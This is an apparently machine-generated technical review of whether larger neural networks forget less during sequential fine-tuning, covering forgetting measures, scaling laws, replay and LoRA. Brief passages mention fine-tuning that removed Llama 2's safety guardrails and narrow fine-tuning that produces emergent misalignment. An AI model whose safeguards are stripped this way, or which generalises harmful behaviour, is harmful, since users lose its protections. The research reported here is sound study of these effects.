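# Effect of model scale on catastrophic forgetting during sequential fine-tuning

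## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured across model sizes

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks or data when a neural network trains on new ones. A network that learns to tell animals apart and then trains only on vehicles may become much worse at telling animals apart. The problem matters for large language models because developers usually adapt an existing model to a new purpose by training it further, often several times. Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained models do, but several later studies of language models found no benefit from size or found that larger models forgot more. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies counted different things as forgetting.

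### Why training on one task damages another

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of a language model into pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of books, websites and papers, called the pretraining distribution. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, and alignment adjusts the model further towards human preferences. Sequential fine-tuning means training a pretrained model on one task after another without going back to the earlier data. The task learned first is called the old task, and the one trained afterwards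 is the new task.

Each training step computes a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters (weights) that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This calculation uses only the new task's examples. If *g*_old and *g*_new are the gradients of the two tasks and η is the learning rate, which scales the step, then one step changes the old task's loss by roughly −η(*g*_old · *g*_new). The old loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposing ones. After thorough training on the old task, *g*_old is close to zero, so this term is nearly zero too, and any increase in the old loss depends mainly on how sharply that loss curves upward along the path the new training takes. Interference is the harm that an update for one task does to another through shared parameters.

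The problem dates to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with one and then on sums with two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials and to zero by the fifteenth, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999). Researchers had expected milder interference. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The same chapter shows that a network which forgets one task while learning a second can learn both when the examples are interleaved. Such a network is large enough to hold both tasks, so adding parameters is not an obvious cure for its forgetting.

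### What a model can forget

In the simplest case, a model forgets an earlier fine-tuning task, which is clearly defined and has a definite score. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-million-parameter language model on four exercises in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed as the model learned each new one.

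Studies of large language models more often measure forgetting of the pretraining distribution, and a single round of fine-tuning is enough to cause it. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on general educational web text, fine-tuned it on mathematical text, and found that its predictions on the general text got worse. Nobody can list everything a model learned in pretraining, so researchers test a sample of it with held-out text or with benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

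A model can also lose a default behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. This is a disposition, something a model tends to do across many situations, rather than an ability. A chat model might stop refusing and still answer every exam question as well as before, so a knowledge test would show no forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark called TRACE on which sequential training weakened instruction-following and safety behaviour as well as general ability. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) cites a more extreme case, in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety guardrails from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on adversarial data. "Forgetting" is an awkward word for that case, because the new data worked directly against the old behaviour, whereas the sums with two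 were never meant to teach wrong answers to the sums with one.

These losses need not move together as models grow. A finding that size protects an earlier image-classification task is weak evidence about refusals.

### Scoring the loss

Even with one test and one kind of loss, which model forgot more can depend on how the drop is calculated. In a hypothetical four-choice test, where random guessing scores 25%, a small model falls from 50% to 45% after fine-tuning on something else, and a large model falls from 80% to 72%. The large model lost more percentage points (8 versus 5), but the small model lost a larger share of its score above chance (20% versus about 15%).

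| Measure | Small model (50 → 45) | Large model (80 → 72) | Which forgot more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss, in percentage points | 5 | 8 | Large |
| Relative loss, as a share of the starting score | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Loss above chance, as a share of the starting margin over 25% | 20% (5 of 25) | 14.5% (8 of 55) | Small |

Absolute loss penalizes models that start with high scores, as larger models usually do. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo et al., 2023) offers this as a possible reason why the larger models in its tests forgot more. Relative loss corrects for the starting score but counts the 25 points a random guesser would get as skill. Loss above chance is arguably the fairest measure for a multiple-choice test, but it becomes erratic when scores are near chance. A model that slips from 27% to 26% has lost half its margin above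 chance, and on a test of ordinary length that drop could be noise.

When there are several old tasks, Chen and colleagues define the forgetting rate as the average, across those tasks, of the model's best score at any earlier stage minus its final score. This is also a measure of absolute loss, so it has the same bias when the models differ in size.

All of these figures also don't show which answers changed. If a model's score on a hundred questions falls from 80 to 72, it may have lost eight correct answers and gained none, or lost twenty and gained twelve. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the later training and wrongly after it, and they count changes in the other direction separately. They argue that facts are not interchangeable,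 and that recalling one US president does not compensate for forgetting another.

Guessing distorts this count, especially for weak models. A model that guesses at random both times on a four-choice test will go from right to wrong on about 19% of the questions (0.25 × 0.75) without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips, (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*), where *a* is the accuracy before, *b* is the accuracy after and *k* is the number of choices. In the invented example, the estimate is about 9 questions in 100 for the small model and 2 for the large one, so an uncorrected count would considerably overstate the small model's forgetting. The correction is probably too small, because it assumes that the questions the model had to guess on the first test are no harder for it than the rest on the second.

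The same reasoning gives a ceiling on how much a model can forget. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options, the share of answers it knows is (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1), which is 33% for the small model and 73% for the large one. Loss above chance is the net fall in that share divided by its starting value.

A model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for code would sometimes answer a plain question about a US president and then continue into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. French describes an older check, which is to retrain the network on the old task and measure how long it takes to relearn it. Networks that had seemed to forget everything often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases where the forgetting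 was more severe.

Forgetting of the pretraining distribution can be measured without test questions by the rise in pretraining loss, which is the cross-entropy on held-out general text after fine-tuning minus the value before. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the lowest loss reached at any earlier point as the baseline instead. Loss falls more slowly as pretraining goes on, so when comparing model sizes, a rise of 0.05 can undo far more training in one model than in another. Marek and colleagues therefore convert the rise into lost pretraining. A value of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text as well as if it had been trained on 10% fewer tokens. *Replay on Demand* (2026) also cautions that a change in loss does not necessarily mean a change in what the model can do, and it measures both.

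None of the measures so far account for how much the model learned in exchange for what it forgot. A model trained for a few steps at a very low learning rate will forget almost nothing because it has barely changed. To address this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained each model on the new task at several learning rates and plotted its accuracy on both tasks at many points during training. The outer edge of these points is the forgetting frontier, the best old-task performance the model can keep at each level of new-task performance. If one model's frontier lies wholly outside another's, it forgets less at every level of new-task performance. If the frontiers cross, which model forgets less depends on how much new learning is wanted.

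### Training methods that change the result

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model. This gives the most freedom to fit the new task, but nothing in the procedure preserves the old behaviour.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to a selected weight matrix. In experiments by Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the thin matrices held less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. But the product of each pair is a full-sized matrix, so training a small number of parameters can still overwrite knowledge anywhere in the weights they modify.

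Evidence on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning is mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. On MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with each method, but lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On a medical examination set, it learned two more answers with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but also lost more, 286 compared with 264. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Some of LoRA's apparent protection in that study may be weaker learning, and a forgetting frontier would separate the two effects.

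Replay mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training data, so the gradient carries some information about the old task. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by mixing pretraining data into its training on human feedback. When the original data is unavailable, researchers can use a similar public corpus, as Riemer and colleagues did, or have the model generate substitute text, as Marek and colleagues did.

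KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. For a single next token, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens, where *p* is the reference model's probability and *q* is the new model's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. A KL penalty adds this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. A higher coefficient preserves more of the old behaviour but hinders new learning. The penalty's effect also depends on the text used to compute it. Marek and colleagues use text resembling the old data, while Riemer and colleagues use the new task's prompts and swap *p* and *q*.

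### Whether a new behaviour stays separate

The measures above track the loss of old abilities, but they don't show how far a new behaviour spreads. Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one restricted kind of example, such as code with security flaws. The resulting behaviour might appear only on prompts that resemble the training examples, or it might spread, so that the same behaviour or a related one appears on quite different prompts. Broad harmful behaviour that arises in this way is called emergent misalignment. A model could still answer every old question correctly while behaving differently on all kinds of prompts, or it could lose half its knowledge while showing the new behaviour only on coding prompts. So if larger models do forget less, it is still an open question whether they also confine new behaviour better, or whether whatever preserves their old skills lets the new behaviour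 spread further.

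## The evidence that larger pretrained models forget less

The best evidence that larger pretrained models forget less comes from image classifiers. Ramasesh and colleagues trained eight pretrained networks of different sizes on one task and then another, and found that the larger networks generally performed better on the old task at the same level of performance on the new one. Later work on language models often finds the same effect, but it is sometimes small, and mixing a little old data into the new training data can reduce forgetting as much as a large increase in model size.

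### Image classifiers from 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters

Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained all eight networks on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in roughly 26,000 categories. Three were Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens. These were ViT-xS, ViT-S and ViT-B, with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters. The other five were ResNets, an older design that passes small filters across the image, and had between 14.0 and 62.6 million parameters.

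The main test split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, into two tasks. The old task was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the new task was to do the same for dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so training on the new task could harm the old one only by changing the shared layers. The team drew each transformer's forgetting frontier from runs at four learning rates and each ResNet's from runs at six.

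For both designs, the frontier moved outwards as the models grew. ViT-xS lost about 6.5 percentage points on the old task while learning the new one, and ViT-B lost less than half a point. Ramasesh and colleagues compare these results with earlier experiments on the same kind of split, in which a small ResNet without pretraining lost close to 40 points. Replay cut that loss to about 5 points, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, cut it to about 20. ViT-B used neither method and still forgot less than the ResNet did with either one.

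The larger model forgot less however the loss is scored. ViT-xS started at 95.3% accuracy on the old task and ViT-B at 99.4%, and random guessing among five categories scores 20%. ViT-xS lost almost 9% of its starting margin above chance, while ViT-B lost well under 1%.

One reason for caution is that the task was easy. A model that is almost always right about five categories may be right by a wide margin, so its internal features could shift a good deal before any answer changed. Harder tests are therefore more informative. Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, into ten tasks of ten categories each and trained ViT-B on them in turn. It lost 1.8 points per task on average and 2.9 at most. They also drew frontiers for all 45 pairs of tasks, and the larger models' frontiers generally lay outside those of the smaller ones, though less cleanly than with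 two tasks.

Separate output layers also make the problem easier, because the model must be told which task each image belongs to. In another test, the team removed that help by using a single output layer for both tasks. The categories stayed the same, but the images changed. For instance, every aquatic mammal was a dolphin and every tree a maple in the old task, and in the new task they were whales and willows. Larger models again forgot less.

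### How the benefit varied between datasets

Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the two-task test on six other datasets, splitting each dataset's categories into an old task and a new one. To summarize the effect of size, they fitted a power law to the models' best average errors across the two tasks, with error proportional to *N*^*c* for a model with *N* parameters. A more negative *c* means that error falls faster as models get larger.

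| Dataset | Exponent, Vision Transformers | Exponent, ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | −0.70 | −0.89 |
| Flower species | −0.99 | −1.53 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −0.31 | −1.06 |
| Bird species | −0.40 | −0.62 |
| Clip art | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| Car models | −0.40 | −0.47 |

Doubling the model's size cuts the average error by 19% with an exponent of −0.31 and by 65% with an exponent of −1.53. On CIFAR-10 the exponent was close to −1, so doubling the size roughly halves the error. The fits used only three transformers and five ResNets, so the exact values deserve little weight, but all twelve exponents are negative.

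Some of these datasets look very unlike the pretraining images, such as SVHN, which consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. When the team froze the pretrained ViT-S and trained only a new output layer, the model reached 31% on SVHN, compared with 92% when they trained the whole network. On pet breeds, the figures were 89% and 91%. The pretrained features already suited pets but needed substantial change for digits, yet larger models did better on both. The transformers improved most steeply with size on flowers and pets, where frozen features already worked well, so size may help less when the new data requires more change. The ResNets don't fit this pattern, since their second-steepest improvement was on SVHN.

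These exponents describe average error, not forgetting. Suppose a model scores *a* on the old task before it trains on the new one, then loses *f* points on the old task and reaches *b* on the new one. Its final average accuracy is (*a* − *f* + *b*)/2. Larger models usually have higher *a* and *b*, so their average can improve even if *f* stays the same or increases. A small model with *a* = 40, *b* = 42 and *f* = 3 ends with an average of 39.5. A large one with *a* = 50, *b* = 52 and *f* = 5 ends with 48.5, although it forgot more.

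Frontiers have the same problem, because they plot remaining accuracy rather than lost accuracy. A frontier can lie further out because the model lost less, because it started higher, or both. On CIFAR-10, *f* was measured directly and fell from 6.5 points to under half a point, so forgetting clearly decreased. The evidence for less forgetting is weaker where there is only a frontier or an exponent.

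### Size helped only after pretraining

To test whether higher starting accuracy explained the result, Ramasesh and colleagues trained the same ResNets on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They then stopped each pretrained ResNet's old-task training early, once its accuracy matched that of the from-scratch network of the same size. The pretrained networks still forgot far less, and the larger ones still forgot less than the smaller ones. The from-scratch networks had nearly the same frontier at every size.

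This is the paper's most useful experiment for understanding the effect of size. The two networks in each pair had the same number of parameters and the same starting accuracy, so neither of those can explain why only the pretrained networks gained from being larger. Extra parameters seem to help only if the network has been pretrained. However, the from-scratch networks needed 15,000 training steps per task, while the pretrained ones needed at most a few hundred. Comparing old-task accuracy at each level of new-task accuracy compensates for some of that difference, but perhaps not all. The team also couldn't run this control on transformers, because ViT-S without pretraining never got above 75% on the old task.

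A later experiment also suggests that size alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks of many widths from scratch, first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on pictures with the correct ones. After the second stage, networks of every size had low accuracy on the random labels. Random labels are an extreme case, since training on the correct labels does not help a network retain them. Harwani and Zheng mainly studied the reverse problem, in which early training makes later learning worse. That harm was severe in their smallest image networks and nearly vanished in the largest.

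More pretraining also reduced forgetting when model size stayed the same. Ramasesh and colleagues saved copies of ViT-S at five points between 50,000 and 250,000 pretraining steps, and each later copy had a better frontier. They also pretrained it on smaller portions of ImageNet-21k, and even with a sixteenth of the images it lost only about 3 points on the old CIFAR-10 task. Labels in the pretraining data were not essential. Among ResNets pretrained with SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image, larger models also forgot less. The team suggests that larger pretrained networks represent different classes in more nearly separate directions, so changes for one class disturb the others less.

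### The first test on language models

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary experiment on language models pretrained on web text, with between 57 million and 8.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on IMDb film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. They made the second stage much longer because the models were fairly robust to forgetting, and a short stage might have shown little of it.

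The best joint accuracy at predicting tokens from film reviews and Wikipedia improved steadily with model size. This measure has the same problem as average error. A model with 8.6 billion parameters predicts both kinds of text better than one with 57 million before any fine-tuning, so it would very likely have the better joint score even if both models forgot equally. The experiment shows that larger models end up better at both tasks, which may be what a developer cares about most, but not that they forget less. The improvement also didn't follow the clean power law that the team found with images.

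A more general problem is that film reviews and Wikipedia articles are both ordinary English prose. Training on one can improve predictions of the other, so a model may have little to forget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether larger models forget less when a new language task conflicts with an old one.

### The damage to pretraining itself

The results so far concern forgetting of tasks learned during fine-tuning. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues also measured the image models' performance on ImageNet-21k, their pretraining task, after fine-tuning on another task. Performance fell sharply in most cases, although the researchers had thought that so much pretraining might leave it almost unchanged.

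| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-21k accuracy after pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN | Share kept after SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-xS | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3% |
| ViT-S | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% | 21% |
| ViT-B | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% | 63% |
| ResNet26 | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| ResNet200 | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Size made a large difference among the transformers. ViT-B kept 63% of its accuracy after learning to read house numbers, while ViT-xS kept 3%. But ViT-B still lost more than 17 points, compared with less than half a point on the earlier CIFAR-10 task. A model can therefore forget very little of a fine-tuned task and still lose a considerable amount of its broader knowledge.

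ResNet200 is more than four times as large as ResNet26, but both lost essentially everything after training on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Size helped somewhat after the milder change to CIFAR-10, where the share the ResNets kept rose with model size from 33% to 47%. ResNet200 also kept far less than ViT-S despite having over three times as many parameters, so parameter count is a poor guide to forgetting when the designs differ.

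Absolute loss would be misleading here, unlike on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on SVHN, ViT-S lost 29 points and ViT-xS lost 26, but ViT-xS started with only 27.

Fine-tuning can rearrange features without destroying them, so some of the knowledge may have survived in a form that the original output layer could no longer decode. A user who needs the original ability still couldn't get it from the model.

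### A scaling law for language models

The best quantitative evidence for language models also concerns the pretraining distribution. For *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple trained five models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. In each fine-tuning run, they updated all of a model's parameters on one of twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, court opinions and program code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mixture from 0 to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs.

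They stopped the clock for each run at the point where the model predicted unseen text from the new domain best. Beyond that point it was memorizing the training examples, and its predictions on fresh text got worse. At that point they measured the loss on pretraining text and fitted the formula

*L*_after = *L*_before + *A* · *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*) · *N*)^α + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and *p* is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The team fitted the constants *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β separately for each domain. The middle term is the part of forgetting that depends on model size, and it shrinks as the model gets larger. It grows with *D* because the model takes more steps to reach its best point and moves further from where it began.

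For arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, the constants are *A* = 1523, *B* = 544, *E* = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. The calculation below uses 30 million new tokens and no replay.

- *D*^β is (3 × 10⁷)^0.30, or about 175. Multiplying by *A* gives about 267,000.
- For the smallest model, *N*^α is (4.1 × 10⁷)^0.74, or about 430,000. The size-dependent term is 267,000/430,000, or about 0.62.
- For the largest model, *N*^α is (1.27 × 10⁹)^0.74, or about 5.46 million. The term is about 0.049.

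Loss is measured in nats, the unit of cross-entropy when it is computed with natural logarithms. The calculation assumes that *N* and *D* are plain counts of parameters and tokens. If both were in millions, the same constants would give a rise of about 270 nats for the smallest model. That can't be right, because a model that guesses evenly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.4 nats.

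A rise of 0.62 nats means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 46%, while a rise of 0.049 nats means a fall of about 5%. The larger model has 31 times as many parameters, and its size-dependent loss is nearly 13 times smaller. Adding the constant *E* brings the two values to about 0.68 and 0.11 nats, so the relative gap narrows but is still large.

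Bethune and colleagues explain the constant *E* as a side effect of the learning rate. They gradually lowered the rate to a very small value during pretraining, which helps a model settle, then raised it again and held it steady during fine-tuning, which undid some of that benefit. They argue that this would happen even if the new data were more pretraining text. For the largest model, *E* accounts for more than half of the predicted rise.

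### The effect of one percent replay

In the formula, mixing in a share *p* of pretraining text has the same effect on the middle term as multiplying the model's size by 1 + *Bp*. For arXiv papers with 1% replay, this factor is 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44, so a 41-million-parameter model with 1% replay should forget about as much as a 264-million-parameter model without it. This amount of replay reduces the middle term by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4, at every model size.

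Applying the formula to several domains, again with 30 million new tokens, shows how widely the predictions vary.

| New text | 41M, no replay | 1.27B, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| arXiv papers | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GitHub code | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
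| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These figures give the size-dependent term in nats and exclude *E*, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. The published exponents are rounded to two decimal places, which alone could change an entry by about a fifth. Even so, size clearly matters most when the new text is very unlike the pretraining text, as with mathematics exercises, and much less when it is another sample of the web. On mathematics, 1% replay protects the smallest model better than a 31-fold increase in size does.

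The formula fits well, with an average error of about 0.5% of the whole pretraining loss, not of the forgetting. If the loss were 3 nats, the typical error would be 0.015 nats, which is small compared with a predicted rise of 0.62 but larger than several of the entries for the largest model with replay. The formula can therefore show that such a model forgets very little, but it isn't precise enough to estimate the amount.

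The learning rate is a more serious concern. Bethune and colleagues pretrained the three smaller models at a peak rate of 0.001 and the two larger ones at 0.0003, then fine-tuned every model at a thirtieth of its own peak. The larger models therefore took smaller steps, which can reduce forgetting on their own. Because they fine-tuned each model at only one learning rate, their results cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of step size.

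One of their checks makes it less likely that the learning rate explains the whole effect. They refitted the formula using only the three smaller models, which all had the same learning rate, and at most 3 million new tokens. It predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models, on 9 and 30 million tokens, with an average error of 0.83%. On a loss of 3 nats, that is about 0.025, which is small compared with the differences between the small and large models. If the lower learning rate had greatly reduced forgetting in the larger models, the error should have been larger, because the formula was fitted only to models that shared one learning rate. The trend within the three smaller models is probably the most trustworthy part of the result.

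Larger models may forget less and still need more compute to recover what they lost. Bethune and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on arXiv papers erased as much as 80% of the smaller models' pretraining progress, and that larger models kept more of theirs. But each unit of progress takes much more compute in a larger model, and the larger models' losses were greater when measured in hours of computing.

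### Replay in instruction tuning

Researchers had already found 1% replay effective in a different setting. In 2022, many language models could follow simple written instructions after training on a large mixture of tasks, but it was unclear whether they could learn new tasks later without being retrained from scratch. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) taught eight new tasks, one after another, to T0, an instruction-following model trained on 50 datasets. The new tasks included simplifying a text, writing a haiku, answering questions about COVID-19 from memory and writing a tweet in a given person's style.

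Scialom and colleagues found that the model catastrophically forgot tasks it could previously do without specific training, but forgot almost nothing when they mixed in 1% of the earlier training data. They compared the model's final score on each task with its best score when fine-tuned on that task alone. On average, the 11-billion-parameter version kept 99.8% of that best score, and the 3-billion-parameter version kept 98.0%.

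These two figures are weak evidence that size reduces forgetting. The smaller model lost ten times as much, but both losses are tiny, and replay had already removed most of the forgetting that size might have prevented. Scialom and colleagues also tested T5-small, a much smaller model without the instruction training, and it too stayed close to its own upper bound. Its haiku score fell from 53.4 to 51.8, while that of the 3-billion-parameter version of T5 fell from 63.0 to 62.3. The largest gap was on the COVID-19 questions, where T5-small lost 9% of its score and the larger version lost 5%. A 3-billion-parameter network with random starting weights could hardly learn the tasks.

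Scialom and colleagues concluded that the ability to keep learning comes from pretraining and not from scale. This partly agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues, who also found that pretraining reduces forgetting. The result is weaker evidence against an effect of size, because every pretrained model in the test kept nearly everything it had learned, which left little room for a difference between sizes to appear.

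### Larger models and longer training

Fine-tuning usually uses little new text, and a model might keep its old abilities mainly because it doesn't train for long. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested a much longer second stage in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, and then on another 300 billion from SlimPajama, a newer, similar collection.

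Without replay, the smaller model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats, from 2.17 to 2.44, and the larger model's rose by 0.23, from 1.75 to 1.98. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as modest confirmation that larger models forget less. The larger model also improved slightly more on the new text, so its smaller rise wasn't the result of learning less. But the two rises differed by only 0.04 nats despite a 25-fold difference in model size, and relative to its starting loss, the larger model's rise was slightly greater, at 13% compared with 12%. With 5% replay, the rises shrank to 0.06 nats for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger.

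Some of the rise came from the higher learning rate rather than the new text. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate at the start of the second stage because the model needed it to learn the new text well. When they raised it in the same way but kept training the 405-million-parameter model on the Pile, its loss on the Pile still rose by up to 0.1 nats before recovering. This supports Bethune and colleagues' explanation for the constant in their formula.

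Both studies found that larger models forget less, but they disagree greatly on how much less. Their setups also differ in almost every other way. Bethune and colleagues pretrained larger models on proportionately more text, while Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained both of their models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smaller one had far more text per parameter. This ratio of text to model size may matter a great deal, as Marek and colleagues argue.

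*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* compares increasing model size with replaying old text as uses of computing power. It covers models from 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English and then other languages, with 100 billion tokens of each. Filling a quarter of each batch with old text used computing power better than increasing model size did, but raising that share from a quarter to a half used it worse. A developer who has the old data can therefore prevent forgetting more efficiently by adding some replay before increasing model size.

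### Support from 2026

Recent evidence that size reduces forgetting is mostly indirect. Two studies report surprisingly little forgetting in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and produce robot movements. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that plain sequential fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the success of its own attempts, caused little forgetting. It lists a large pretrained model as one of several necessary ingredients, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any of them. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns against applying lessons from small networks trained from scratch to large pretrained ones. Both studies are better evidence for pretraining than for size, because a large pretrained model differs from a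 small untrained one in both size and pretraining.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of size more carefully in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, though on artificial tasks. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple prediction problems, withheld one rare problem for up to 1,280 steps at a time, and then briefly brought it back. They kept the total number of examples of the rare problem the same for every gap length. Narrow networks learned a little about the problem each time it appeared and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it.

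This comes close to directly observing that larger networks forget less, even without earlier pretraining. It seems to conflict with the results for the from-scratch ResNets, which gained nothing from size, possibly because the rare problem kept coming back, giving a wide network many chances to learn it alongside the common ones, whereas the old CIFAR-10 task never returned. Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with some invented tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their updates for different tasks interfered less. This result concerns retention during one long training run on mixed data, and it may not carry over to sequential fine-tuning, where *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between new learning and old abilities at every model size it tested.

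## The evidence that size does not protect language models

Several studies of language models have found that larger models forget as much as smaller ones, or more. In the clearest case, Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the same model on the same small datasets, and the largest lost the biggest share of its general ability. These studies suggest that forgetting depends mainly on the training data, the training objective and how far the model moves from its starting point, and little on the number of parameters. The evidence is good for the effects of the objective and the distance moved. It is weaker for the claim that size matters little, because the studies either gave every size the same training settings or compared only a few models, and one survey of released models found slight evidence that larger models forget less.

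### Early signs that larger models forget more

In 2023, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned language models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks and found that forgetting increased with size. Their explanation was that the larger models had higher starting scores. If that is right, the trend may come from measuring forgetting as the absolute drop in score.

Later papers disagree about what Luo and colleagues found. Riemer and colleagues correctly read the numbers as a sign that larger models forget more during fine-tuning, and Harmon and colleagues summarize the paper the same way. *RL's Razor* instead cites it, alongside Ramasesh and colleagues, as evidence that forgetting shrinks with size.

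### Four sizes of the same model

Riemer and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models and checked whether starting scores could explain the result. They used Qwen 2.5 Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-following model, in sizes of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each with LoRA on five tasks, most of them from Luo and colleagues: simplifying a text, replying to someone in a given emotional state, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, and they averaged the results over seven random seeds.

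They measured general ability before and after training as the average score on six benchmarks. These cover common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), academic knowledge (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), programming (HumanEval) and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Average score after training | 38.8 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 47.4 |
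| Absolute loss, in points | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Relative loss | 19.2% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| Gain on the new task, in points | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The larger models also lost a larger share of their starting scores, so their higher starting scores do not explain the trend. The trend is weaker but still present after correcting for guessing. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so random answers would score roughly 20 points on this average. Of their starting points above 20, the smallest model lost about 33%, the two middle ones about 37% and the largest about 43%. The smallest model would have the greater relative loss of the two extremes only if guessing scored more than about 32 points, which is not possible on these benchmarks.

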